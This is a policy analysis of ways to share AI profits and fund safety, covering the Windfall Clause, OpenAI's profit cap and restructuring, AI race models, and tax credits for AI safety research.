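The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author object, in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, that a government with trillions of dollars in AI shares would want them to rise, and so would have reason to relax regulation, promote chip sales and suppress competition. If a new safety rule reduced the companies' value by a tenth, the fund would lose $700bn and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. A safety pause also reduces revenue from profit taxes, but taxpayers don't see that loss as a smaller cheque.

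Schneier and his co-author use Norway as an example, saying that its oil fund's holdings have not made oil companies greener and that dependence on oil has held back climate policy. They offer no measurements, and Norway depends on oil for tax revenue as well as for returns on its shares, so the example is weak evidence about the effects of public share ownership.

Research on pollution gives better support. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private organisations under American clean-air and drinking-water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Many of these organisations had no private shareholders, so the problem might be smaller at a company the state half owned.

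Nuclear power shows that private ownership doesn't remove the conflict. The Soviet state owned the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and had kept known design faults from its operators. But a private company ran the Fukushima plant in Japan when three reactors melted down in 2011, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government.

Profit can favour safety when an accident would stop the owner's income. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) studied American reactors that price-regulated utilities had sold to companies competing in the electricity market. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. A reactor earns its owner nothing while it is shut down, whereas an AI developer might keep selling a model after it had harmed someone else.

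Norway reduces the conflict in its offshore oil industry by dividing the work among separate bodies. Since 2004, one agency has managed the country's oil resources and another has regulated safety, while Petoro, a state-owned company, manages the state's stakes. In an American version, the Treasury would house the commission but have no role in AI safety rules.

The state could also hold votes without a claim on profits. A golden share lets its owner veto certain decisions, and the Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's merger with Nippon Steel. A golden share in each frontier developer, limited to safety decisions and paying no dividend, would capture no rent, but it would let the public stop a dangerous release without making every household's yearly payment depend on AI share prices.

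## The Windfall Clause

Unlike the Sanders bill, which would take shares from AI companies by law, the Windfall Clause would be voluntary. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes the proposal, which was developed at the University of Oxford. While their profits were still modest, companies would sign a binding contract with an outside body, promising to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. The outside body could sue for the money and would distribute it for the benefit of people everywhere.

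### The schedule in dollars

The amount a company owes depends on its yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a schedule that works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120tn a year, roughly its present level.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share given away |
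|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120bn to $1.2tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2tn to $12tn | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50% |

The good project in the running example would owe nothing, because even its full $100bn of receipts is below the first threshold. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the only company above that threshold was the oil producer Saudi Aramco. NVIDIA, which earns $310bn a year at its latest pace, would now also be above it and would owe 1% of the $190bn over the threshold, or $1.9bn. A company that earned $2.4tn, or 2% of world output, would owe $251bn, just over a tenth of its profit.

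The second bracket includes small payments so that a company that has made them for years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract. The thresholds grow with the world economy, so a profit does not count as a windfall merely because the world has become richer.

Like the Windfall Trust's progressive tax, the schedule is based on total profit, which is a poor measure of rent. It also gives nothing back to companies that fail. Suppose a developer plans a break-even project a hundred times larger than the one in the running example, spending $1tn for a one-in-five chance of $5.5tn. If the project succeeds, the developer owes $671bn on its $4.5tn profit. On average across success and failure, investors fall $122bn short of breaking even in today's money, so they refuse to fund the project.

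O'Keefe and colleagues reply that profits this large are too unlikely to influence what companies do now. That argument is reasonable for a company that considers a windfall very unlikely, but not for one raising money to earn it. They add that some loss of incentive may be acceptable, because AI can harm people who have no stake in the company.

A very profitable company could also save money by splitting in two. Two separate companies that each earned $1.2tn would owe a total of $21.6bn, while a single company that earned $2.4tn would owe $251bn. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the contract cover subsidiaries, but to prevent this saving it would also have to bind companies that shareholders had split off.

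### What the promise costs a company

The promise is cheap while a windfall seems unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5tn a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488bn a year. They value that promise at $649m in 2019, after reducing each payment by 10% for every year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1bn. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447m that year.

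The low expected cost matters legally. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable and could plausibly benefit the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the pledge to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100m. Zuckerberg later made $5.3bn from the options, but that doesn't show the grant was unreasonable in 2005.

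In return, a signer might win goodwill from customers, attract researchers who care about its ethics, and face less risk that a government will seize its profits. These benefits would begin at once, while the cost would come much later, if at all.

The cost of signing has probably risen a lot since 2020. Suppose a company now sees a 10% chance of earning 2% of world output every year from 2036. Even if the world economy doesn't grow, the promise would cost the company about $106bn in today's money, or 7% of Anthropic's value at its listing. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall became more likely.

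### OpenAI's profit cap

The closest real case is a promise OpenAI made in 2019, when it set up a company under its nonprofit to raise money from investors. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. It negotiated later investors' caps individually. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now".

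A cap set at the right level can capture rent precisely. In the running example, investors have a one-in-five chance of success and need a 10% return, so they must receive 5.5 times their money when they win. With a cap of 5.5 times, the break-even project still goes ahead. If the good project succeeds, its investors keep $55bn and the nonprofit gets $45bn. Counting the chance of failure, the nonprofit receives $9bn on average, which is the whole rent. With a cap of 5 times, investors refuse both projects, and with a cap of 100 times, the nonprofit gets nothing from either.

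The right cap depends on the investment's odds of success, which a tax office cannot know. Negotiating the cap helps because investors can refuse to invest if they think it is too low for the risk. They also agree to the cap before they spend anything, so nobody takes a quasi-rent from them afterwards.

However, a cap gives investors less reason to protect profits above it. With a cap of 5.5, the good project's testing returns only $0.83 per dollar to them, instead of $1.50. The nonprofit would receive the rest of the benefit, so the testing would still be worth its cost to investors and the nonprofit combined. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, so it had the power to insist on such testing.

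In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The deal lifted old restrictions on raising capital and gave Microsoft 27% of the company (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received shares worth about $130bn, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), written by the chair of OpenAI's board. The foundation will receive more shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone. Agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California added safety commitments, including one that lets the nonprofit veto new models (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*).

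In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit gave up far too much. It had held most of the rights to future profit in a company worth well over $500bn, and afterwards it owned about 26% of the company. Mowshowitz concedes that an earlier plan would have left the nonprofit with almost nothing.

The stake and the cap pay out in different circumstances. In the running example, a 26% stake would give the foundation $14.3bn if the break-even project succeeded, while a cap of 5.5 would give it nothing. If the good project succeeded, the stake would give it $26bn and the cap $45bn. The foundation therefore gained a share of ordinary profits and lost much of its claim on extraordinary ones, the kind the Windfall Clause covers. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely those extraordinary profits are and how high the individual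 caps were.

The OpenAI Foundation's assets were worth $167bn on paper at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2bn in shares and $26.8bn in rights to more, according to a tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States. It gave away about $41m in 2025, or one four-thousandth of its assets, but its giving has since increased. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1bn of grants and paid out several hundred million in the eight months to December 2026. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI.

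Nearly all of this wealth is in OpenAI, whose shares do not yet trade publicly. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June but had not settled the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares to fund grants, though each sale would reduce its claim on any later windfall.

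O'Keefe and colleagues had cited OpenAI's profit cap as a precedent for their proposal, but OpenAI dropped the cap while it was still losing money. A Windfall Clause could also be dropped if the company and the recipient were free to renegotiate it, especially if the same people influenced both.

### A race between developers

The clause was mainly a plan for sharing wealth, but it might also make AI safer by reducing the reward for winning a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of such a race. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

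Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to a developer, where e stands for enmity. The developer doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the developers know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by choosing just under 0.3. Winning at that level is worth almost 0.3 to the rival, while losing is worth only (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1, so the rival cuts its safety. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.25. The rival could then win only by going below 0.05, and winning there would be worth no more to it than losing, since (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05.

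In general, for a lead of Δ, the leader's safety s must satisfy s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s. The highest safety level that satisfies this is Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity e. In the example, the winner therefore has a 75% chance of causing a disaster, even though both developers would prefer a safer race.

Knowing developers' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two developers, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, average safety is 0.63 if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. It falls to 0.41 if everyone knows everyone's capability, because close rivals then realise how close they are. In most versions of the model, adding developers also increases the danger.

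### Adding a pledge to the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise that the winner will donate a share τ of the prize. The developers rate the causes that receive the money on a scale d. A value of 0 means that donating the money is as good as winning it, and a value of 1 means that it is as bad as a disaster. The winner's safety becomes

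s = (Δ/e) × (1 − τd)/(1 − τ),

up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this to the same race.

| What happens to the winner's prize | Winner's safety | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps it all | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Half goes to causes rated 20% as bad as disaster | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| Half goes to causes rated as bad as disaster | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.025 |

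The winner gives up the same amount in the last two rows, but safety improves only when the developers like the causes. In the middle row, a safe outcome is worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser. A developer therefore has much less to fear from losing than it had without the pledge, and is less tempted to cut corners. In the last row, a safe outcome is worth 0.5 to the winner and 0.1 to the loser. Both values are half what they were without the pledge, so the rival has exactly as much reason to undercut the leader as before.

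The illustrative schedule would do little in this model. The winner of a prize worth 2% of world output would have to donate 10% of the prize, which raises safety from 0.25 to 0.27 if the developers rate the causes at 0.2. With a prize worth 10% of world output, safety reaches only 0.29. The schedule has no effect when the prize is the size of the good project.

### What the model implies for a tax

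A tax that every developer had to pay would work like a pledge in this model, with the treasury in place of the charity. Taking half the prize would make the race safer only if the losing developers valued what the government did with the money. An American company might value American public services to some extent, but a Chinese rival might see the same revenue as help for an enemy. Spending that both sides value, such as research into diseases or AI safety, should do more to make the race safer.

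This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that when the winner gives away half its prize, the loser's benefit from avoiding a disaster also halves. That assumption is odd because the value of survival doesn't depend on how much money the winner keeps.

If avoiding disaster is instead worth 0.2 to everyone, and the winner gets a further 0.8 in profit, the original race is unchanged, with safety at 0.25. But if a tax takes half the profit and the government wastes it, safety rises to 0.30, because winning is now worth only 0.6 while losing is still worth 0.2. If both developers value the government's spending as much as the profit, safety rises to 0.50. In this version, a smaller prize does improve safety, but using the money well improves it more. Jensen and colleagues' race model, in which a tax on the prize leaves the loss from a disaster unchanged, supports the same conclusion.

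The second version seems more realistic for a disaster that kills people. The original may suit a lesser disaster in which developers lose only profit, such as an accident that leads governments to ban the technology. Neither version includes the monetary cost of safety, so neither shows how a tax on later profits can make testing less worthwhile for a developer.

A pledge and a tax could also add up to more than the profit itself. The clause counts profit before tax, and American companies can usually deduct donations only up to 10% of their income. Under a 78% tax, a company in the clause's top bracket could owe up to $1.28 on an extra dollar of profit. Basing the pledge on profit after tax would solve this. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed and widely accepted tax replace the pledge, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify. They still see an advantage in the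 clause, because its money could go to people anywhere, while a national tax mostly benefits one country's citizens.

### When developers gain by signing

Bova and colleagues first suppose that developers decide whether to pledge before anyone knows who is ahead. With two developers, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, each has an expected payoff of 0.58 without a pledge. If both promise to donate the entire prize, neither has any reason to race and the winner is perfectly safe. Each then receives 1 − d, where d is their rating of the causes and a lower rating is more favourable, so both gain by signing if d is below about 0.42.

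The limit rises as the race gets more dangerous. It is 0.61 when enmity is 0.8, and 0.67 when there are five developers at the original enmity. The five developers would sign even if they preferred a rival's victory to the donations, because the race without a pledge is so likely to end badly.

Waiting until the leader is known often makes agreement easier. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, if both developers rate the causes at 0.2, a pledge of 79% of the prize is enough for perfect safety. Even after giving that much away, the leader's expected value from the race rises from 0.25 to 0.84, because the pledge removes a 75% chance of disaster. But a leader so far ahead that it can already choose perfect safety only loses by signing.

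These gains depend on how dangerous developers think the race is. A leader that believes it would be 95% safe without a pledge won't pledge more than a quarter of the prize to causes it rates at 0.2, because the pledge can remove only the remaining 5% risk. Executives who are confident in their own safety work would therefore refuse the large pledges that do the most good.

The model also treats safety only as a delay, but some safety work makes an AI system more useful and may help its developer win. No one has measured enmity between AI companies, or how their leaders would rate a list of charities. The numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

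### Who controls the donations

A pledge may make company bosses race harder if they choose where the money goes. Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023). In one reader's summary, which Larks endorsed, a chief executive owns 10% of a company and, without the clause, can spend 10% of the profits freely. With half the profits pledged, the executive can spend only 5% freely but also directs the pledged 50% to favoured causes. That may be worth more to someone who already has more money than they can spend and who cares about politics.

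The race model supports Larks's argument, though the effect is modest. If half the prize goes to causes that the winner values fully and the loser considers as bad as a disaster, safety falls from 0.25 to 0.22. It can't fall below 0.20, the size of the lead, unless the developers prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

Another reader replied that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the money to a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that management would probably still greatly influence how the trust was set up, and doubted that board supervision would help much, because many technology founders hold extra votes or have boards full of friends. A rule that the money must do as much good as possible would be too subjective to enforce.

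Larks's solution is to name the beneficiaries in advance, for example by paying everyone in the world the same amount of cash. This seems right, because rivals would know exactly what the winner's donations would pay for, and the winner couldn't use them to gain political influence. But a list written today may suit the world badly when the windfall comes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the public a say through elections or international organisations, which would keep more flexibility but leave rivals less sure of what they were agreeing to.

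Naming beneficiaries settles who gets the money but not who controls the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately do not address that second question, and any shares a company gave away under their plan would carry no voting rights.

### Investors and rivals that don't sign

If only some developers sign, investors may prefer the others, which can keep all of a windfall. The most responsible companies would then have the most trouble raising money. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid such effects.

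*The Windfall Clause* suggests donating shares instead of cash, and letting signers sell new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. A prior claim helps little if the company must still donate the same total, since somebody has to bear the cost. Exempting the new shares completely would protect their buyers but shrink the pledge. A company that doubled its share count after signing would owe donations on only half its profits.

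Bova and colleagues propose that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed. No company could then lose business to a rival by signing first. But a single company could still block the agreement by refusing to sign, and a new developer might join the race later without signing.

An industry-wide agreement might also break competition law by reducing pressure on the signers to compete. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online analysis of the clause in English law, considers a breach unlikely but serious, since it would void the contracts. It advises companies not to publicise their pledges loudly or urge rivals to join, and to ask the regulator for an opinion beforehand. Limiting publicity would be awkward, because good publicity is much of what a company gains from signing.

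### Taking the winner to court

According to Bova and colleagues, a signer would rarely want to abandon the clause mid-race, because returning to an unrestricted race would leave it worse off. But once a company has won safely, the danger has passed and it would be better off keeping the money. If the developers think there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, pledging half the prize raises safety to 0.32 instead of 0.45.

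Courts could make payment more likely, but weak remedies are the clause's most serious legal problem, according to the analysis of English law. When a company breaks a contract, an English court normally orders it to pay for the resulting loss. Suppose a developer breaks its pledge two years before a windfall by selling its best model to a company that hasn't signed. A judge might decide the windfall was too speculative to count, and award very little. The court could instead order the developer to keep its promise, but it usually won't do so if the other side gave nothing in return, or if an innocent buyer already owns the model.

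O'Keefe and colleagues think such a sale would make little sense. The price would count as profit under the clause, so the developer would gain only if the buyer paid more than the model was worth to the developer. This argument holds for a model that everyone knows to be worth trillions. But if the developer sells early for $100bn, while the market still doubts the model's value, it owes nothing.

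Better drafting would solve some of these problems. The contract could ban some kinds of sale and require the developer to give notice of others. The recipient could promise something in return, so the pledge would no longer be a pure gift. A company could also hand over shares at the start, as OpenAI did with its foundation. The recipient would then own part of the company and would not have to win a lawsuit to establish its claim.

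The clause would be hardest to enforce against a company that had become more powerful than the courts. A company that earned a tenth of world output could hire the best lawyers, use its own AI to search for loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the recipient's legal costs, and giving the recipient access to the same AI for any lawsuit. They admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. A tax office would have the same trouble, though it could start collecting while the company was still weak enough to be made to pay.

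## Tax credits for safety research

A tax credit for safety research would lower the price of safety work, whereas a profit tax or a Windfall Clause mostly changes how much of its later profits a developer keeps. The credit could therefore lead a purely commercial developer to fund work that mainly protects other people, such as the $100m programme that saves the company only $50m of profit but spares outsiders $1bn of harm.

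### Credits, deductions and losses

A deduction reduces the profit on which a company pays tax, while a credit reduces the tax itself. If a profitable American company spends $100m on testing, deducting the cost at the 21% company tax rate saves it $21m. A 25% credit would save it $25m. An American company that claims the existing research credit must subtract it from its deduction or accept a smaller credit, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&D Deductibility* (2025). Under the same rule, a company that took the full 25% safety credit would deduct only $75m and save $40.75m in total.

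A company without profits has no tax for a credit to reduce. It can save the credit for later, but the developer in the running example has only a one-in-five chance of making a profit next year, so a credit of 25 cents is worth about 4.5 cents to it today. A profitable group such as Alphabet would get the full 25 cents at once. A refundable credit, which the state pays in cash when a company owes no tax, would give both companies the full amount at once. A transferable credit, which the developer could sell to a company that does owe tax, would be worth nearly as much to the developer, though buyers would want a discount.

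### How American law treats research now

American companies can again deduct the cost of domestic research in the year they pay for it. PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) explains that the rule applies to tax years beginning after 2024 and covers software development, but not research abroad. In the previous three years, companies had to spread the deduction over five years and could take only a tenth of it in the first year.

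The separate research credit dates from 1981. *Bad breaks*, a brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, puts its value at between 11.1% and 15.8% of spending above a benchmark based on the company's past. Companies need a profit to use the credit, except for small businesses, which can set it against their payroll taxes.

Large technology companies gain much from both. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) calculate in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla reported $8.8bn of research credits for 2025. The credit costs the government about $22bn a year in total, according to an official estimate cited in Gardner (2026), *Meta's Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low*. The four companies saved another $13.8bn by catching up on deductions from earlier years, which rewarded research they had already done.

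Neither tax break distinguishes safety research from capabilities research, so they make both cheaper without changing their relative cost. Most of the money goes to whichever has the larger budget. If a credit had covered all of Anthropic's research computing in the July week for which the company published figures, about 94% of the credit would have gone to work other than safety.

The computing that AI developers rent may not qualify for the credit at present. A company can claim the credit for renting computers only if someone else owns and runs them elsewhere and the company isn't their "primary user". The rule stops companies from claiming the credit by renting their own machines to themselves. But AI developers often reserve whole blocks of a data centre, and in June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to let such contracts count. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit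 Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the request because reserving capacity is different from owning it. That argument is reasonable as tax law, but the change would mostly subsidise capabilities research. OpenAI expected to spend $50bn on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), though part of that serves customers.

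### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan

*Racing to Safety*, by law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, makes the most ambitious proposal for a safety credit. They say AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Anthropic's figure of 6% implies a ratio of at most 16 to 1 for research computing, so the imbalance may be smaller there.

The tax scholar Narotzki describes the plan in a review of an earlier draft. Developers would get credits, faster write-offs or direct subsidies for spending they could verify, including work on making models behave as intended, testing them against attack and understanding how they reach their answers. Buyers of AI products that met a recognised safety standard would also get a credit. Developers whose systems caused preventable harm would pay a tax surcharge and repay their earlier tax benefits. The penalties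 would fund independent safety research and better tests.

The research credit is modeled on a 1983 American law that encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that hundreds of such drugs have since been approved. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and the law's tax credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers are in the same position, citing OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team that received only 1% to 2%. But the 1983 law also gave each new drug seven years of protection from competitors, so the credit was not solely responsible for the approvals. Drugs also have a much clearer measure of success than AI safety does, because they must pass a regulator's tests before anyone can sell them.

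Arbel suggests that the buyers' credit could be worth 10% of the price of tokens from a certified model. It would help loss-making developers immediately, because it would raise their sales instead of reducing their taxes. It could also influence foreign developers that sell to Americans, as American energy-efficiency credits led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. However, the subsidy would depend on sales, not on the cost of safety work. At Anthropic's latest revenue, a 10% credit for all its customers would cost $6.8bn a year, nearly three times the upper bound on the company's spending on safety computing. A certified developer would gain nothing from exceeding the standard. The lower price would also encourage more use of AI, whereas a token tax would discourage it.

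The penalties also need careful design. If the penalty for an accident is only the return of past credits, a developer that claimed $250m for $1bn of testing would pay $250m, while one that tested nothing would pay nothing for a similar accident. A surcharge would reach the second developer, but Faivre and Cen caution that AI's harms vary so much that a tax has to target a particular one. Funding public research from penalties would also leave researchers short of money in years without accidents, when there might still be time to prevent one.

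### A 25% credit for spending more than last year

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a simpler credit in early 2025. Axios reported that ARI wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget bill because the party had almost no interest in new AI rules. The law that passed in July restored the immediate deduction for domestic research but contained no safety credit.

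Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give a developer a 25% credit if it spent more on eligible research than in the year before. The developer would have to publish its findings, with sensitive details removed, and keep an up-to-date public policy on how it assesses and responds to risks as its models improve. The Treasury and the tax office would run the scheme with advice from technical agencies, and it would expire after ten years.

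ARI's documents leave the size of the benefit unclear. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $1bn of profit that spends $40m on eligible research and has $10m of its profit exempted from tax. This exemption is an extra deduction rather than a credit. If the developer spent $30m the year before, the proposal could mean any of the following.

| Reading of the proposal | Tax saved |
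|---|---|
| 25% credit on all $40m | $10m |
| 25% credit on the $10m increase | $2.5m |
| $10m of profit exempt from a 21% tax | $2.1m |

The first reading creates a jump in the credit. A developer that raised its spending from $30m to $30.1m would collect about $7.5m, while one that cut its spending slightly would get nothing. The second reading avoids the jump but gives little incentive to spend more, because each extra dollar this year also raises next year's baseline. A growing developer would gain 25 cents now and lose 25 cents a year later, a net gain of about 2 cents at a 10% discount rate.

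The baseline is also too easy to beat in an industry growing this fast. If a developer's research budget rose from $10bn to $40bn and its safety budget only from $600m to $1.2bn, safety's share would fall from 6% to 3%, yet the developer would still qualify for the credit. Setting the baseline as a share of the research budget would fix this by encouraging developers to devote a larger share to safety, though they could also meet it by spending less on capabilities.

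Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or tradeable for developers that lose money. Without that change, it would do little for OpenAI.

Under the publication rule, a developer's willingness to publish a result is some evidence that it isn't capabilities work labeled as safety research, because developers guard the methods that make their models better than their rivals'. Letting developers remove many details before publishing would weaken this check.

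### Do research credits work?

American companies have generally done more research when the tax breaks for it were more generous. SIEPR cites earlier work in which each dollar of the research credit produced more than a dollar of extra research. When Congress delayed the deduction in 2022, the most research-intensive public companies cut their research spending by 11.6% in the first year. However, some companies don't claim the credit because they fear an audit.

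But companies can report more research without doing more. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a programme that cut a company's tax rate to 15% if its research spending reached a set share of its revenue. From 2008 the normal rate was 25%, and the threshold for large companies was 3%. A company with revenue of 1bn yuan and profit of 100m yuan could save 10m yuan in tax by raising its research spending from 28m to 30m yuan.

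Tax records showed far more companies just above the thresholds than a smooth distribution would contain. Companies that the programme had barely affected before 2008 began to cluster there only after the rules changed, which suggests the tax cut caused the clustering. In 2011 the tax cut raised reported research by 25% at large companies, 17% at medium-sized ones and 10% at small ones.

Chinese accounts list research as part of administrative costs. Other administrative costs dropped sharply at the thresholds, a sign that some companies had relabelled office expenses as research. Using a model of how companies choose between real research and relabelling, Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. A working paper by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) had estimated that relabelling made up 30% of the increase in reported research, rather than of the total.

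Suppose a safety credit had similar effects. A developer that spent $1bn on safety last year reports $1.25bn this year, but 30% of the increase is other work relabelled as safety, so only $175m is new safety work. A 25% credit on all reported safety spending costs the state $312.5m, or $1.79 for each dollar of new safety work. If the credit applies only to spending above a fixed baseline of $1bn, it costs $62.5m, or 36 cents per dollar of new work. The choice of baseline matters more than the amount of relabelling.

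The Chinese figures are only a rough guide, because that programme offered a much larger reward for reaching a threshold. Relabelling may also be easier to hide in AI, where the same engineers and chips can be used for both safety research and other research.

Arbel replies that developers already have enough reason to invest in capabilities, so devising elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into them would be irrational. But a developer could relabel its ordinary research as safety work and claim the credit without changing what it does. Existing tax breaks for research offer little reassurance. Wamhoff and Gardner note that the companies lobbying to keep the research deduction included a brewery, a sausage business and a maker of casino games.

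### Choosing what qualifies

Training a model to follow instructions is a hard case for a safety tax credit. People compare the model's answers, and developers use their choices to adjust the model. This training can teach the model to refuse to help with a weapon, but it also makes the model better at the tasks customers pay for. ARI's list of eight eligible areas includes making AI systems "align with human values", which could cover most of this training.

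A developer would do the training anyway because it helps sell the product. If the developer spends $400m on it, a 25% credit means the government gives up $100m and gets no extra training in return. A 25% credit changes the decision only for work that protects between 75 cents and $1 of profit per dollar spent. Developers would do work above that range without the credit, and wouldn't do work below it even with the credit. The $100m programme that protects $50m of profit needs a credit of 50%.

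The simplest way to define eligible work is to list it. The list should be narrower than ARI's, which also includes data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. It should cover tests for dangerous abilities, protection of model files against theft and monitoring of a developer's own AI agents, which are easier to recognise and less likely to pay for themselves. Officials could also require companies to act on what they find, as with Britain's larger deduction for cutting emissions. But new methods would not qualify until officials added them to the list.

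An outside certifier could judge new methods, and would understand them better than a tax inspector. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so firms able to do this work may soon exist. If developers choose and pay their own certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient, so the tax office could assign them instead.

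Paying for results would avoid the need to sort expenses. The state might pay a developer when outside testers succeed less often in tricking its model into dangerous behaviour. But Arbel warns that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a developer could earn the money by doing capabilities research. The payment would have to reward only improvement beyond what greater capability would predict, measured with tests the developer had not seen. It also would not reward research that discovers a new danger without fixing it. A narrow list of eligible expenses with independent certifiers seems the best start, with payments for results limited to problems that testers can measure well.

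### Combining a credit with a rent tax

Under a 78% cash-flow tax, the state already pays 78 cents of every dollar a developer spends. A 25% credit on the full dollar would raise the state's share to $1.03. The developer would make $3m by spending $100m on testing, even if the testing were useless, much as an oil company can profit from Britain's deduction for emissions equipment.

The solution is to apply the credit first and let the developer deduct only the remaining cost, as American law does with the research credit. For each dollar spent on safety research, the developer receives a 25-cent credit and deducts the other 75 cents at 78%, which saves it another 58.5 cents. It pays the remaining 16.5 cents, three-quarters of the 22 cents it would have paid without the credit.

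| What $1 of testing costs the developer | 21% tax | 78% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Full deduction, no credit | 79¢ | 22¢ |
| 25% credit and full deduction | 54¢ | −3¢ |
| 25% credit, deduct the remaining 75¢ | 59.25¢ | 16.5¢ |

If the credit rate is s and the tax rate is t, the developer pays (1 − s)(1 − t) for each dollar of testing. It also keeps 1 − t of each dollar of profit that the testing protects, so the tax rate cancels out and the return is b/(1 − s), where b is the return without tax or credit. With a 25% credit, testing that returned $1.50 per dollar returns $2.00, whether the tax is 21% or 78%. No credit below 100% makes useless work profitable in itself. A government could get the same result by allowing the full deduction and adding a smaller credit of s × (1 − t), which is 5.5 cents per dollar when s is 25% and t is 78%.

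This works only if the developer can use its deductions. If a loss-making developer expects a 50% windfall tax later and gets no loss refund, the same testing returns $0.75 per dollar spent, down from $1.50 without the tax. A refundable 25% credit raises the return to $1.00, which recovers only a third of the amount lost to the tax. A full loss refund would address the cause by letting the developer recover the value of its deductions.

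### Grants and mandatory standards

With a grant, officials choose the work and pay for it directly. They can support research that no developer would find profitable and make the results public. A grant of $312.5m could buy up to $312.5m of safety work, while a credit on all spending bought $175m of new work for the same money. A credit limited to spending above a fixed baseline would buy that $175m for only $62.5m, because the developer would pay the rest. Grants also depend on officials picking the right projects, and researchers outside the companies may lack access to the newest models.

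Subsidies can affect rivals too. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a race model in which giving developers more resources can improve safety when there are few developers, and so can a public project that puts safety first. But in the race that Jensen and colleagues model, helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals can backfire. Both models concern general support, not credits for safety alone, but a credit for work a developer would have done anyway is general support in practice. That is another reason to make the credit refundable, since otherwise it would mainly help companies that are already profitable.

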